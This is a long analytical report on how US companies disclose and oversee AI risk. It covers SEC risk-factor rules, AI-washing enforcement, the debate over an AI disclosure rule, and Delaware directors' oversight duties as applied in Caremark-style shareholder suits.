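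Andrew Jones, who wrote the Conference Board's report, instead told Cybersecurity Dive that the increase reflects how quickly AI has become embedded in companies. Large businesses now use it in product design, logistics and credit modelling. Differences between industries partly support him. In 2024, energy companies were half as likely as banks to mention AI, whereas the rates should have been similar if lawyers had simply copied the same paragraph from one another. Disclosure also rose outside the US legal system. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found a clear increase after 2023 among the large European companies in the S&P Europe 350, although their lawyers also read other companies' reports and some of these companies also list their shares in New York.

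Researchers at Maastricht found that, for 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business. They examined 20 companies that had done this for the first time, and 12 of them mentioned AI in connection with cyber attacks. These 12 may be reporting a real new exposure rather than copying other companies' warnings, since a company that has never bought an AI tool can still lose money to a criminal with a cloned voice. That exposure is unrelated to how much risk the board accepts from the company's own AI systems.

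The repetitive wording is harder to assess. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found broad boilerplate in all three of their groups, including the technology companies, which ought to know most about the subject, but they say they had no systematic way of measuring how common it was. They also review earlier research on cybersecurity, which found that companies wrote more about the risk after the SEC issued guidance. Researchers still disagree about whether those disclosures improved.

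A stronger test would be whether the warnings predict later problems such as AI failures, lawsuits or losses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not test this. They list two academic studies of AI disclosure that cover several years, by Cao and colleagues (2024) and Donelson and colleagues (2025), but the data in both end in 2023, before most large companies had an AI risk factor. Neither study could therefore show whether the many warnings added since then identify the companies most likely to have trouble.

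The evidence so far suggests that copying explains most of why AI risk factors spread so quickly and are worded so similarly, while exposure helps to explain which industries have the most warnings. Investors could learn something from an AI risk factor in 2023, when only one in eight large companies had one. Now that most have one, investors can learn very little from its presence, and a company that still omits it may be more interesting.

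### Which boards put a committee in charge

Investors can learn a little more about who is responsible for AI from the proxy statement, which a company sends to shareholders before they vote at a meeting. It describes the board's committees and how directors oversee risk. Wenger, an analyst at Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, examined the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, the largest companies in the S&P 500. ISS, a Glass Lewis competitor, reviewed the disclosures of 3,048 US companies of all sizes, and ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* gives a figure for the S&P 500.

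| Count | Companies | Disclose board oversight of AI | Give it to a committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 80 of the 100 largest by revenue, 2025 | 48% (16% in 2024) | 40% (11% in 2024) |
| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 | 54% | 34% |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500, 2025 | 22% | – |
| ISS | 3,048 companies, January 2026 | 8% | – |

EY's 48% is the share of companies that mentioned AI when describing the board's oversight of risk, a slightly different measure from the others. Even so, the two counts of very large companies are close, and disclosure is much less common among smaller companies. Companies are far more likely to report an AI risk factor than to say who on the board handles it. In the S&P 500 in 2025, at least 72% of companies reported an AI risk factor and 22% described the board's oversight of AI. Some boards may oversee AI without mentioning it, since they are not required to describe it separately.

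EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards now have a committee for technology in general, up from 15% in 2022. Most companies have instead assigned AI to an existing committee, usually audit. The share of companies citing AI experience for at least one director has grown faster, from 11% in 2022 to 37% this year.

Companies disclose much more about their oversight of cybersecurity than of AI. In EY's 2025 group, 99% described how often management reports to the board or a committee on cyber risk, while only 9% did so for AI. The cyber figure rose from 44% in 2019 to 77% in 2023, when the SEC adopted rules requiring companies to describe how they govern cyber risk. Disclosure had already grown voluntarily by then, but the rules probably account for much of the increase since.

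Naming a committee to oversee AI also doesn't show what the committee decides. At Lockheed Martin, the defence company, the full board has primary oversight of AI, and three committees cover particular subjects. The audit committee discusses AI in finance and accounting, another assesses it in classified programmes, and the governance committee oversees a plan that includes training AI developers in ethical principles. Meta assigns AI development and related risks to its privacy and product compliance committee. Citigroup's proxy statement is the most explicit about generative AI. The bank's technology committee reviews information from management about its "policies, practices and standards" for the technology, which suggests that management writes them and directors review them.

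## US disclosure law on AI and the penalties for misleading investors

No US securities rule requires a company to publish its risk appetite for AI. The SEC requires listed companies to warn investors of material risks and to describe how the board oversees risk in general. A company can do both without disclosing, or even setting, a tolerance for wrong answers from its AI. But if it makes misleading statements about its AI, the SEC can fine it and shareholders can sue. That threat probably influences the wording of AI risk factors more than the disclosure rules do.

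### What companies must disclose

Most of the rules are in Regulation S-K, which covers the parts of a filing outside the financial statements. Item 105, on risk factors, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky", according to the text reproduced in the National Law Review. The codified version on FindLaw shows that the company must also explain concisely how each risk affects it and, if the discussion exceeds 15 pages, include a summary of no more than two pages.

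Corporate Compliance Insights traces the risk factor requirement to SEC guidance from 1964, which covered only "speculative" securities. The SEC turned the guidance into a rule for all offerings in 1982 and extended it to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. In 2020 it replaced "most significant" factors with "material" ones and told companies to move generic risks to the end of the section, hoping for shorter and more specific warnings. Recent AI risk factors still contain boilerplate, which suggests that the 2020 changes have not worked well for AI.

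Item 105 does not require a company to state how much risk it will accept. The online retailer whose assistant issues refunds could comply without disclosing its limit on the assistant's errors.

Item 407(h), which the SEC adopted in 2009 after the financial crisis, is the rule that deals most directly with boards. It requires a company to describe the extent of the board's role in overseeing risk, such as how the board carries out that oversight, and the effect on the board's leadership structure. Because the rule covers all risks together, a company can satisfy it with a few paragraphs about the audit committee that never mention AI. This helps explain why only 22% of S&P 500 companies described the board's oversight of AI in 2025.

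Cybersecurity has a separate disclosure rule, Item 106, adopted in 2023. It requires a company to describe the board's oversight of cyber risk, name any committee responsible and explain how that committee learns about the risks. The company must also describe management's role and relevant expertise. A companion rule requires companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. These rules could apply if an attacker tricked the retailer's assistant into leaking customer records, but they generally would not if the assistant misread the refund policy and gave away money.

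Even Item 106 does not require a company to state its appetite for cyber risk. The SEC proposed requiring companies to disclose how often the board discusses cyber risk and whether any director has expertise in it, but dropped both requirements from the final rule. An AI rule copied from Item 106 would require companies to disclose which committee receives the reports, but not any limits the committee had approved.

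In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements. The omission must make something the company did say misleading. A board that never mentions its AI risk appetite is therefore fairly safe under that rule. The legal risk is greater if a company claims to set strict limits on AI risk and routinely ignores them, unless the claim is so vague that a court dismisses it as puffery.

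### Why the warnings are long and cautious

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a reason to publish many warnings. It protects a forward-looking statement in a private lawsuit if the company identifies it as forward-looking and attaches "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could cause results to differ from the forecast. It also protects the statement if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. For example, a retailer that forecasts savings from its AI assistant can reduce its legal exposure by warning that the assistant's errors may force it to bring staff back. Courts had developed a similar protection, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, before the Act.

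The protection covers predictions but not claims about the present, so a retailer that says its assistant already answers 95% of questions correctly cannot rely on it. It also does not apply to actions brought by the SEC or to initial public offerings, although a doctrine developed by the courts may still help a company in an initial offering.

SEC chair Paul Atkins blames these incentives for the length of risk factors, which he calls "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" (Foley & Lardner, *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, 2026). His explanation plausibly applies to the AI warnings too, since the law rewards a company for naming the ways its AI might fail but not for publishing how often it fails.

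### When "may" is misleading

A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, has applied this hypothetical-risk doctrine to two of the largest technology companies.

The first case concerned Alphabet, Google's parent. In the spring of 2018, Google found that a software fault in its social network, Google+, had left private data from hundreds of thousands of profiles open to outside developers. An internal memo warned that disclosing the fault would probably attract regulators' attention. Alphabet had told investors in its annual report that privacy and security failures could harm the business, and it said in its next two quarterly reports that those risk factors had not materially changed. The fault became public in October, when *The Wall Street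 Journal* reported it.

A lower court dismissed the investors' suit, but the Ninth Circuit revived much of it in *In re Alphabet* (2021). The court reasoned that warnings about purely future risks can mislead a reasonable investor if some of those risks have already happened. Alphabet had fixed the fault before filing the reports, but the court did not accept that this made it immaterial. The company agreed in 2024 to settle for $350 million.

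*In re Facebook* (2023) extended the doctrine. Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that improper access to user data could damage its business, but the company had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to the business, and no such harm was apparent when it filed the report. The majority held that the warning could still be misleading because it presented misuse of data as hypothetical when it had already occurred, even if nobody yet knew how much damage would follow. One of the three judges dissented on this point, reading the warning as Facebook did. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Facebook had already paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle charges over similar wording.

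Both decisions came early in the litigation, so the court ruled only that the investors' allegations were sufficient and did not decide whether they were true. Other courts may be more lenient toward companies. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), a case about food safety, the Sixth Circuit said that risk factors warn about the future and that investors do not normally read them as a report on the present.

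Applying the doctrine to generative AI takes care because a generative model always makes some errors. Suppose the retailer's annual report says its assistant "may" give customers wrong information. If the assistant has already paid out $30 million in refunds that customers were not owed, and managers have told the risk committee, investors could argue that the warning concealed a known loss. *Alphabet* and *Facebook* would support them. But if reviewers find only a few harmless mistakes in each week's sample, the same sentence is much easier to defend, because investors can be expected to know that chatbots make mistakes, and a handful would not be material to a large company.

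The difficult cases are in between, such as a steady error rate well above what the company planned for. Investors suing for fraud must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. If the company had set a written tolerance, a report telling directors that the assistant had breached it would be useful evidence that the company itself considered the errors unacceptable and that senior people knew about them. Lawyers therefore have some reason to be nervous about precise tolerances, and may prefer a looser statement that nobody can breach. However, whoever drafts the next filing could see from the same report that the word "may" in the old warning is no longer accurate, while a company that measures nothing could repeat the warning without noticing the problem.

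A company can usually fix the problem by disclosing what has already happened. The retailer could write that its assistant has issued incorrect refunds and that the company suspended automatic payments in March as a result. Some securities lawyers also suggest opening the section by stating that past events appear only as examples and that the warnings do not indicate whether a risk has already occurred. That statement might help with minor errors, but it would be a weak defense against an allegation that the company concealed a large one.

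### Penalties for exaggerating AI

Regulators have so far paid more attention to AI washing. In March 2024 the SEC announced its first two settlements on the subject, with the investment advisers Delphia, of Toronto, and Global Predictions, of San Francisco. From 2019 to 2023, Delphia falsely told clients and the public that it used machine learning to analyse clients' own data, such as spending and social media activity, when choosing investments. In 2021 it admitted to SEC examiners that it had never built an algorithm to use this data, but it kept making similar claims in its advertising. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not substantiate the claim.

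Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. Both were small firms, and the SEC charged them under the rules for investment advisers, so the cases provide little evidence of what a listed company must include in its annual report.

Presto Automation is a better comparison because its shares traded on Nasdaq. The company sold Presto Voice, an AI system that took orders at restaurant drive-throughs. According to the SEC's order of January 2025, the company at first failed to disclose that another firm owned and operated the speech recognition in every unit it had deployed. After introducing its own version, Presto claimed that the product eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders needed help from workers outside the restaurant. The SEC also faulted Presto's procedures for getting accurate information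 into its filings. It ordered Presto to stop violating the law but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

The SEC objected to what Presto told investors about the workers supporting its software. The case was partly about reliability, since software that understood customers well enough would not have needed so many workers. But the SEC's order did not find that the system got too many customers' orders wrong, and Presto could have complied by disclosing the human help and continuing to sell the same product. The undisclosed workers may even have been a useful safeguard for restaurant customers.

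Shareholders sued Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to estimate whether borrowers will repay. Upstart had promoted its model as more accurate than traditional credit scores. The investors alleged that the model underestimated defaults because it did not adjust adequately to rising interest rates and the end of pandemic support payments, and that the institutions funding Upstart's loans pulled back as a result. In May 2022 Upstart cut its revenue forecast and disclosed that it was holding far more loans on its own books. Its shares fell 56% in a day, from about $77 to about $34.

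In *In re Upstart Holdings* (2023), a federal court in Ohio dismissed only part of an investor lawsuit over Upstart's statements about its model for predicting loan defaults. The court treated some of the company's praise for the model as puffery, but held that more specific claims about its advantage over traditional lending models could be misleading if the investors' allegations were true. The court did not find that the model had failed. Although the case did not involve generative AI, its reasoning could apply to a company that advertises its chatbot's accuracy when its own tests contradict the claim.

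Of these cases, only Upstart was mainly about a model that allegedly gave wrong answers, and the legal question was still whether the company had misdescribed the model. Delphia and Global Predictions claimed capabilities that they did not have or could not prove. None of these outcomes required a company to withdraw an AI system, add a human check or keep errors below a threshold. A company that admits its system is unreliable has a good defence against a charge of AI washing, even if its board has done nothing about the errors.

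Companies can also mislead investors about AI that they do not own. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), a post on the directors' liability blog The D&O Diary, discusses a class action against Reddit. The shareholders allege that Reddit played down the damage that Google's use of AI was doing to its business. The post predicts many more suits alleging that companies failed to disclose risks from AI. A board that sets excellent limits on its company's own AI could therefore still face a suit over what the company disclosed about another company's AI.

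### The dispute over an AI disclosure rule

On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to represent investors' views, recommended that companies disclose more about AI. The committee's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. The SEC does not have to follow the committee's advice.

The committee wanted the SEC to require three disclosures, according to the draft quoted in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (Ervine, 2025). A company would define what it means by "artificial intelligence". It would describe the board's mechanisms for overseeing AI, "if any". It would report how it deploys AI and, if material, the effects on its internal operations and on consumers. The committee thought these disclosures could fit within existing items of Regulation S-K, including Item 106, without a separate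 chapter on AI.

The SEC Investor Advisory Committee's best argument for its recommendation is that investors cannot compare companies when each one decides what counts as AI and whether to mention the board. The recommendation drew partly on Deloitte and USC Marshall's research into annual reports, according to Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025). The conflicting counts of AI risk factors support the recommendation, as does cybersecurity disclosure, in which nearly all very large companies now describe how management reports to the board. Caroline Crenshaw, then the only Democrat on the Commission, called the recommendation "very helpful" in the SEC's *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025).

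Atkins opposed it at the same meeting. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), he said the SEC should not write new requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. Existing rules already require a company to explain how AI affects its financial results, when it is a material risk and when it is an important part of the business model. In a speech the following March, he added that a growing list of disclosure items can bury the information investors need. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* also reports that another commissioner, Mark Uyeda, warned against using securities law as "a backdoor attempt to regulate AI".

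In *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, Commissioner Hester Peirce (2025) asked why disclosures should be uniform when a company with a handful of employees uses AI so differently from a global one. She thought a question about board oversight could push companies to create "a superfluous AI oversight function". This objection is serious because few boards would want to say they have no AI oversight, so some might set up a committee mainly to have something to report. Power makes a similar criticism of box-ticking in risk management.

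Peirce also noted that the committee had limited only the third disclosure to material information, and argued that the SEC lacks authority to require disclosure of immaterial facts unless Congress tells it to. That argument would apply well beyond AI. Item 407(h), for example, requires every company subject to it to describe the board's role in risk oversight, whether or not the information is material. Regulation S-K's line-item requirements generally lack a materiality qualifier, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026).

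Atkins can point out that most S&P 500 companies began reporting AI risks without any AI-specific rule, and the committee can reply that those warnings are mostly vague. But the committee's recommendation would not have produced much better information about the limits boards set on AI. A company could comply by writing that its audit committee reviews AI twice a year, without revealing whether the audit committee had ever approved an error threshold or stopped a launch. The D&O Diary, which broadly favours the recommendation, criticises it for not expressly requiring companies to disclose the risks of the AI they deploy.

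A rule aimed at limits might instead require a company to disclose whether it has set measurable tolerances for its most important AI systems, and who approved them. This would be more useful to investors than the name of a committee, but it would also be more open to Peirce's objection, since companies might adopt easy tolerances just so they could report having them.

### Where SEC rulemaking stands in late 2026

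The SEC has not adopted the committee's recommendation, and most of its other plans would reduce disclosure. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) invited comments by April 13 on how to limit the whole regulation to material information. In May the SEC proposed changes that would let more than 80% of public companies disclose less because of their size.

Atkins argued in February that companies could concentrate on their more distinctive risks if their risk factors did not have to list "nearly every conceivable contingency", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) lists a standard set of baseline risks among the possible solutions. If the SEC treated AI errors as one of these, many generic AI warnings could disappear from annual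 reports, and investors would lose little. Atkins has also suggested a safe harbor from some lawsuits over risk factors. A narrow version could encourage shorter and clearer warnings, while a broad one might weaken the pressure on companies to update a warning that AI "may" fail after a serious failure has occurred.

The SEC planned to propose a "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices" in October 2026, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026), but does not appear to have done so by early December. On November 13, it proposed a related overhaul of executive pay disclosure, which it presented as part of the same move towards materiality (SEC, 2026). Companies preparing annual reports for 2026 must therefore still use the general rules to decide what to disclose about AI.

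Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, said that the SEC would not dictate which AI models firms use, but that firms remain responsible for the results and for telling investors how they use the tools. Enforcement may strengthen the duty to inform investors. In late October the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures to investors, as EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that SEC lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. A case against a company for saying too little about its AI would be new, since the cases against Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto were mainly about claiming too much.

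## Delaware's duty of oversight applied to AI

A company that is honest about its AI can satisfy securities law even if its directors never ask whether the AI works. Shareholders who want to hold those directors responsible must instead rely on company law, which for most large US companies is Delaware law. About two thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there, as is Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose directors must also consider a public purpose.

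A company can incorporate in Delaware without having an office there. Many do so for the state's long record of precedents and its specialist Court of Chancery, where judges decide company disputes without juries. The law of the state of incorporation governs disputes between directors and shareholders whichever court hears them, so a federal judge in Minnesota would apply Delaware law to the directors of the health insurer UnitedHealth. A few well-known companies have left, including Tesla, which moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

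Shareholders usually bring these claims as derivative suits, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any money they win goes to the company. They must first ask the board to sue or persuade the court that asking would be futile because at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability or are not independent. Many suits fail at this point.

### The business judgment rule and its gap

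Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. Unless shareholders can rebut the presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest, a judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. A board that studies an AI assistant's test results, accepts a 3% error rate and approves the launch is therefore well protected, even if the launch goes badly. Without the rule, directors might avoid any venture that could fail, which most shareholders would not want.

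The rule protects decisions, so it is less help to directors who never considered a risk. Chancellor William Allen addressed this problem in *Caremark* (1996), a suit against the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for bringing them important information. He approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, quotes his description of this kind of claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

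The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). It held that directors can be liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, which usually means ignoring its warnings. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because they had set up a reasonable system and its failure did not show bad faith.

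Shareholders have to prove bad faith, which is hard. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do so, but it does not let them excuse disloyalty or bad faith. A director who misreads a report on an AI system is at worst careless, but one who understands from the report that the system is breaking the law, and decides to leave it running, may have to pay damages. Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to executives within their own areas in a case about McDonald's. A chief technology officer could therefore face a claim as well.

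### What the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing failed to do

For two decades, shareholders rarely succeeded with these claims. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In 2015 a listeria outbreak caused by the company's products killed three people, and Blue Bell had to recall everything it sold and stop production. A lower court dismissed the suit because Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and regular inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received a series of worrying test results that the board's minutes did not mention. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, and held that managers' safety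 work could not make up for the lack of any system at board level.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it and that employees' safety complaints had no way of reaching the directors. They also alleged that after the first crash the directors treated it mainly as a public relations problem and did not investigate whether the aircraft was safe. The court allowed the claim against the directors to proceed on both grounds. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, as The Irish Times' *Meta trial becomes test of board culpability over corporate scandals* (2025) reports.

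Both courts were deciding only whether the suits could continue, so they assumed the allegations were true. The first trial of such a claim, against Meta's directors over Facebook users' privacy, began in July 2025 and ended after a day of testimony in a settlement, which Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) puts at $190 million. The limits of directors' liability therefore remain unsettled, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

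### When a bad model becomes the board's legal problem

Directors almost certainly do not breach the duty of oversight just because an AI model performs badly. In *Citigroup* (2009), shareholders argued that the bank's directors had ignored signs that the market for risky mortgages was collapsing. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim because the duty does not make directors personally liable for misjudging a business risk. Judges have not entirely ruled out a claim over a purely commercial risk, but it would be extremely hard to win. An AI project that wastes money or annoys customers would usually be this kind of risk.

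Two cybersecurity cases are closer to AI because they involved failures of technology. In 2021 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of the hotel company Marriott over a breach of the records of up to 500 million guests. Hackers had obtained the records from a reservation system that Marriott acquired when it bought Starwood. Marriott's board had received regular reports on cyber risk, and falling short of industry security standards did not amount to breaking the law. In 2022 the court also dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose update hackers had used to reach as many as 18,000 customers. The full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack became known, but it had assigned the subject to committees, and the judge distinguished poor reporting from no reporting.

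These cases suggest that directors have considerable protection even where a risk is central to the business and their oversight is mediocre. The protection may be weaker for AI. Criminals caused the harm at Marriott and SolarWinds, whereas a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice is the company's own product. A company can also use AI to comply with the law. If a bank relies on an AI system to detect money laundering, a failure of that system could put the bank in breach.

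Matera, a law professor, argues on these grounds that AI can become a critical risk in the *Marchand* sense, though he does not think this changes the legal test. Directors don't have to understand how a model works internally, but they must make a good-faith effort to see that someone validates and supervises it. He adds that a board cannot consciously ignore a warning it never receives. But if an AI system produces the warnings, directors should take notice of signs that it has stopped working. For example, if the bank's money-laundering alerts fell by half while regulators were asking more questions, a board that knew both facts would have reason to investigate the model.

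It probably makes more sense to ask whether the task is critical than whether AI is. For example, a company that makes insulin pumps might add a generative assistant that advises patients on doses. Patients could die if the advice is wrong, and federal law requires device makers to investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries. If the directors have no way of hearing about unsafe advice, their position resembles that of Blue Bell's directors. If a board committee receives three quarterly reports of patients harmed by wrong doses and does not discuss them, shareholders could use the second route. But if the committee responds to the first report by restricting the assistant to general questions, the directors are probably safe from liability, even if the restriction comes too late for some patients.

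If an online retailer's AI assistant misquotes prices in 2% of conversations and the company loses $30 million by honouring the lower prices, that is a business risk like the one in *Citigroup*. The directors would very likely defeat an oversight claim even if they had never seen an error rate. But if the assistant regularly quotes less than the company then charges, the practice may violate consumer protection law. Directors who learned of this from a regulator's letter and chose to continue because it was profitable could face a claim, even though mispricing doesn't endanger lives. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a February 2026 ruling on ignored reports of sexual misconduct. The Court of Chancery confirmed in that ruling that the second route to liability, ignoring warning signs, extends beyond product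 safety.

*Does AI Care About Caremark?*, by the law firm Akin, goes further, arguing that patchwork oversight by operational staff is not enough and that boards must take a company-wide view of AI risk. That is sound advice for the pump maker, but it seems too strong as a description of what the law requires of every company, given how little oversight was enough at SolarWinds.

### Shareholder suits over AI

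By early December 2026, no court appeared to have held directors liable for failing to oversee AI. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had ruled on such a claim. But shareholders have filed at least seven derivative suits that involve AI, six of them about data that the companies used to train their models.

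The newest suit, *Rosen v. Pichai*, is against Alphabet's chief executive Sundar Pichai, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and ten other directors and officers. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, reports that the shareholder, Phil Rosen, filed the 74-page complaint on November 11 in a federal court in California. Rosen alleges that the directors let Google build its AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices while telling investors that its AI was responsible. He claims breach of fiduciary duty, unjust enrichment and misleading proxy statements. He also argues that, because investors did not know about the legal risk, Alphabet overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion buying back its own shares. Alphabet had not responded by late November.

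To show that the directors were warned, Rosen cites copyright cases against Google from July 2023 onwards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026). An unproven lawsuit is a weaker warning than a failed safety test, since many suits against large companies come to nothing. But senior people do hear about lawsuits, and a board that never asked its lawyers about one would look careless or worse.

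The complaints repeat one another, just as the risk factors they criticise do. Hershberger's *Shareholder Sues Nvidia For Damaging the Company With Improper AI Training* (2026) quotes an accusation of "adopting and implementing an unlawful business strategy", and the complaint against Alphabet uses the same words. The Alphabet complaint and one against the software company Adobe both describe an "ask forgiveness not approval" model, according to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026). The suit against Microsoft differs slightly, with allegations that include hiding problems with the capacity and user experience of Copilot, the company's AI assistant, according to The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* covers a similar copyright suit against Apple's leaders.

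| Company | Incorporated in | Suit | Main allegation about AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Delaware | April 2026, California | Directors knew that pirated books were in the training data | The D&O Diary |
| Microsoft | Washington | June 2026, Washington | Directors allowed copyright infringement and hid problems with Copilot | The D&O Diary |
| Nvidia | Delaware | Reported August 2026, Illinois | Directors adopted a strategy of using unlicensed books, videos and voices | Hershberger |
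| Apple | California | August 2026, California | Directors knowingly used copyrighted material | Law360 |
| Alphabet | Delaware | November 2026, California | Directors let Google use pirated works and people's voiceprints | Rijo |

All five are in federal courts, and none appears to have produced a ruling on directors' duties. The sixth suit over training data is a second one against Adobe's directors, filed in June by lawyers for other shareholders, according to Daily Journal's *Adobe hit with derivative suit over AI training claims* (2026). Delaware law would not directly govern the claims against Microsoft's and Apple's directors.

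Even a victory for these shareholders would not settle whether an unreliable model breaches the duty of oversight. They mainly allege that directors knowingly chose to break the law, which Delaware lawyers call a *Massey* claim after a 2011 case about a coal company that ignored mine safety rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School publication, lists this as a form of bad faith separate from a failure of oversight. The harm is also still uncertain. Newell's *AI IP Litigation and the New Frontier of D&O Risk* says the cases feel like placeholders because the huge copyright liabilities they predict have mostly not materialised. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is the exception. Newell works for Gallagher, a broker that sells insurance to directors and so has little reason to play down the danger.

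The suit against UnitedHealth's directors comes closest to a claim about bad model output. In Cohen Milstein's *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), filed in Minnesota on August 7, a Swedish fund manager and Rhode Island's state pension fund allege that the insurer cut off rehabilitation for elderly and disabled patients strictly according to an algorithm's predictions. Patients who appealed won 99.7% of the time, according to the complaint. The shareholders say that official findings and press investigations reached the board, but that the directors neither changed the practices nor ordered a meaningful review. Such inaction would fall under the second route, which covers ignored warnings.

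The algorithm is apparently nH Predict, which patients in a separate suit describe as an AI model (*Amended Complaint*, 2024). It forecasts how long patients need care and does not generate text. The 99.7% figure covers only denials that were appealed, and patients with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal, so it is not the algorithm's error rate. Even so, a board that knew nearly every appeal succeeded would have had good reason to ask for a sample of the denials that nobody appealed. None of the allegations has been proven, and the case could succeed or settle without any ruling on AI, because the algorithm is only one part of a 224-page complaint that also alleges Medicare fraud, antitrust violations and insider trading.

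### How the law shapes minutes, charters and reports

Boeing offers the best evidence of what boards gain from better procedures, because shareholders sued its directors twice. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision Reaffirming That Caremark Liability Turns* (2026) reports that the board overhauled its oversight and created an aerospace safety committee after the 737 MAX crashes. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing aircraft in flight, and shareholders alleged that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit on August 13, 2026. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) reports that the court held that the board had robust reporting and had exercised business judgment.

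A company with a critical AI system can copy this fairly easily. The committee's charter would name the system or the safety risk it creates, management would have to report on it at fixed intervals, and the minutes would record what directors asked and decided. Matera also recommends keeping records of validation and of how problems reach the board. A charter that only adds "AI" to the audit committee's list of subjects would be weaker evidence of oversight, particularly if AI never appears in the minutes.

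Lawsuits can also lead to new board committees. When Alphabet settled an earlier derivative suit over antitrust compliance, it agreed to set up a board Risk and Compliance Committee. The lawyers told the judge in *Response to June 18 Court Order (ECF No. 90) Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that the reforms would ensure "direct and regular oversight". Rosen wants something similar for copyright and biometric privacy. Such a committee might later restrict the data Google trains on, but creating it would not do so.

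The duty of oversight has a real weakness as a source of limits on AI, because courts examine whether directors received information and responded in good faith but let them decide how much error to accept. Power's complaint that staff in risk management produce evidence of control instead of thinking about what could go wrong applies here too. Boeing's new committee did not prevent the door plug from failing, although it probably helped the directors win in court. Still, regular reports would give a conscientious director the chance to demand a limit, which Blue Bell's directors never had.

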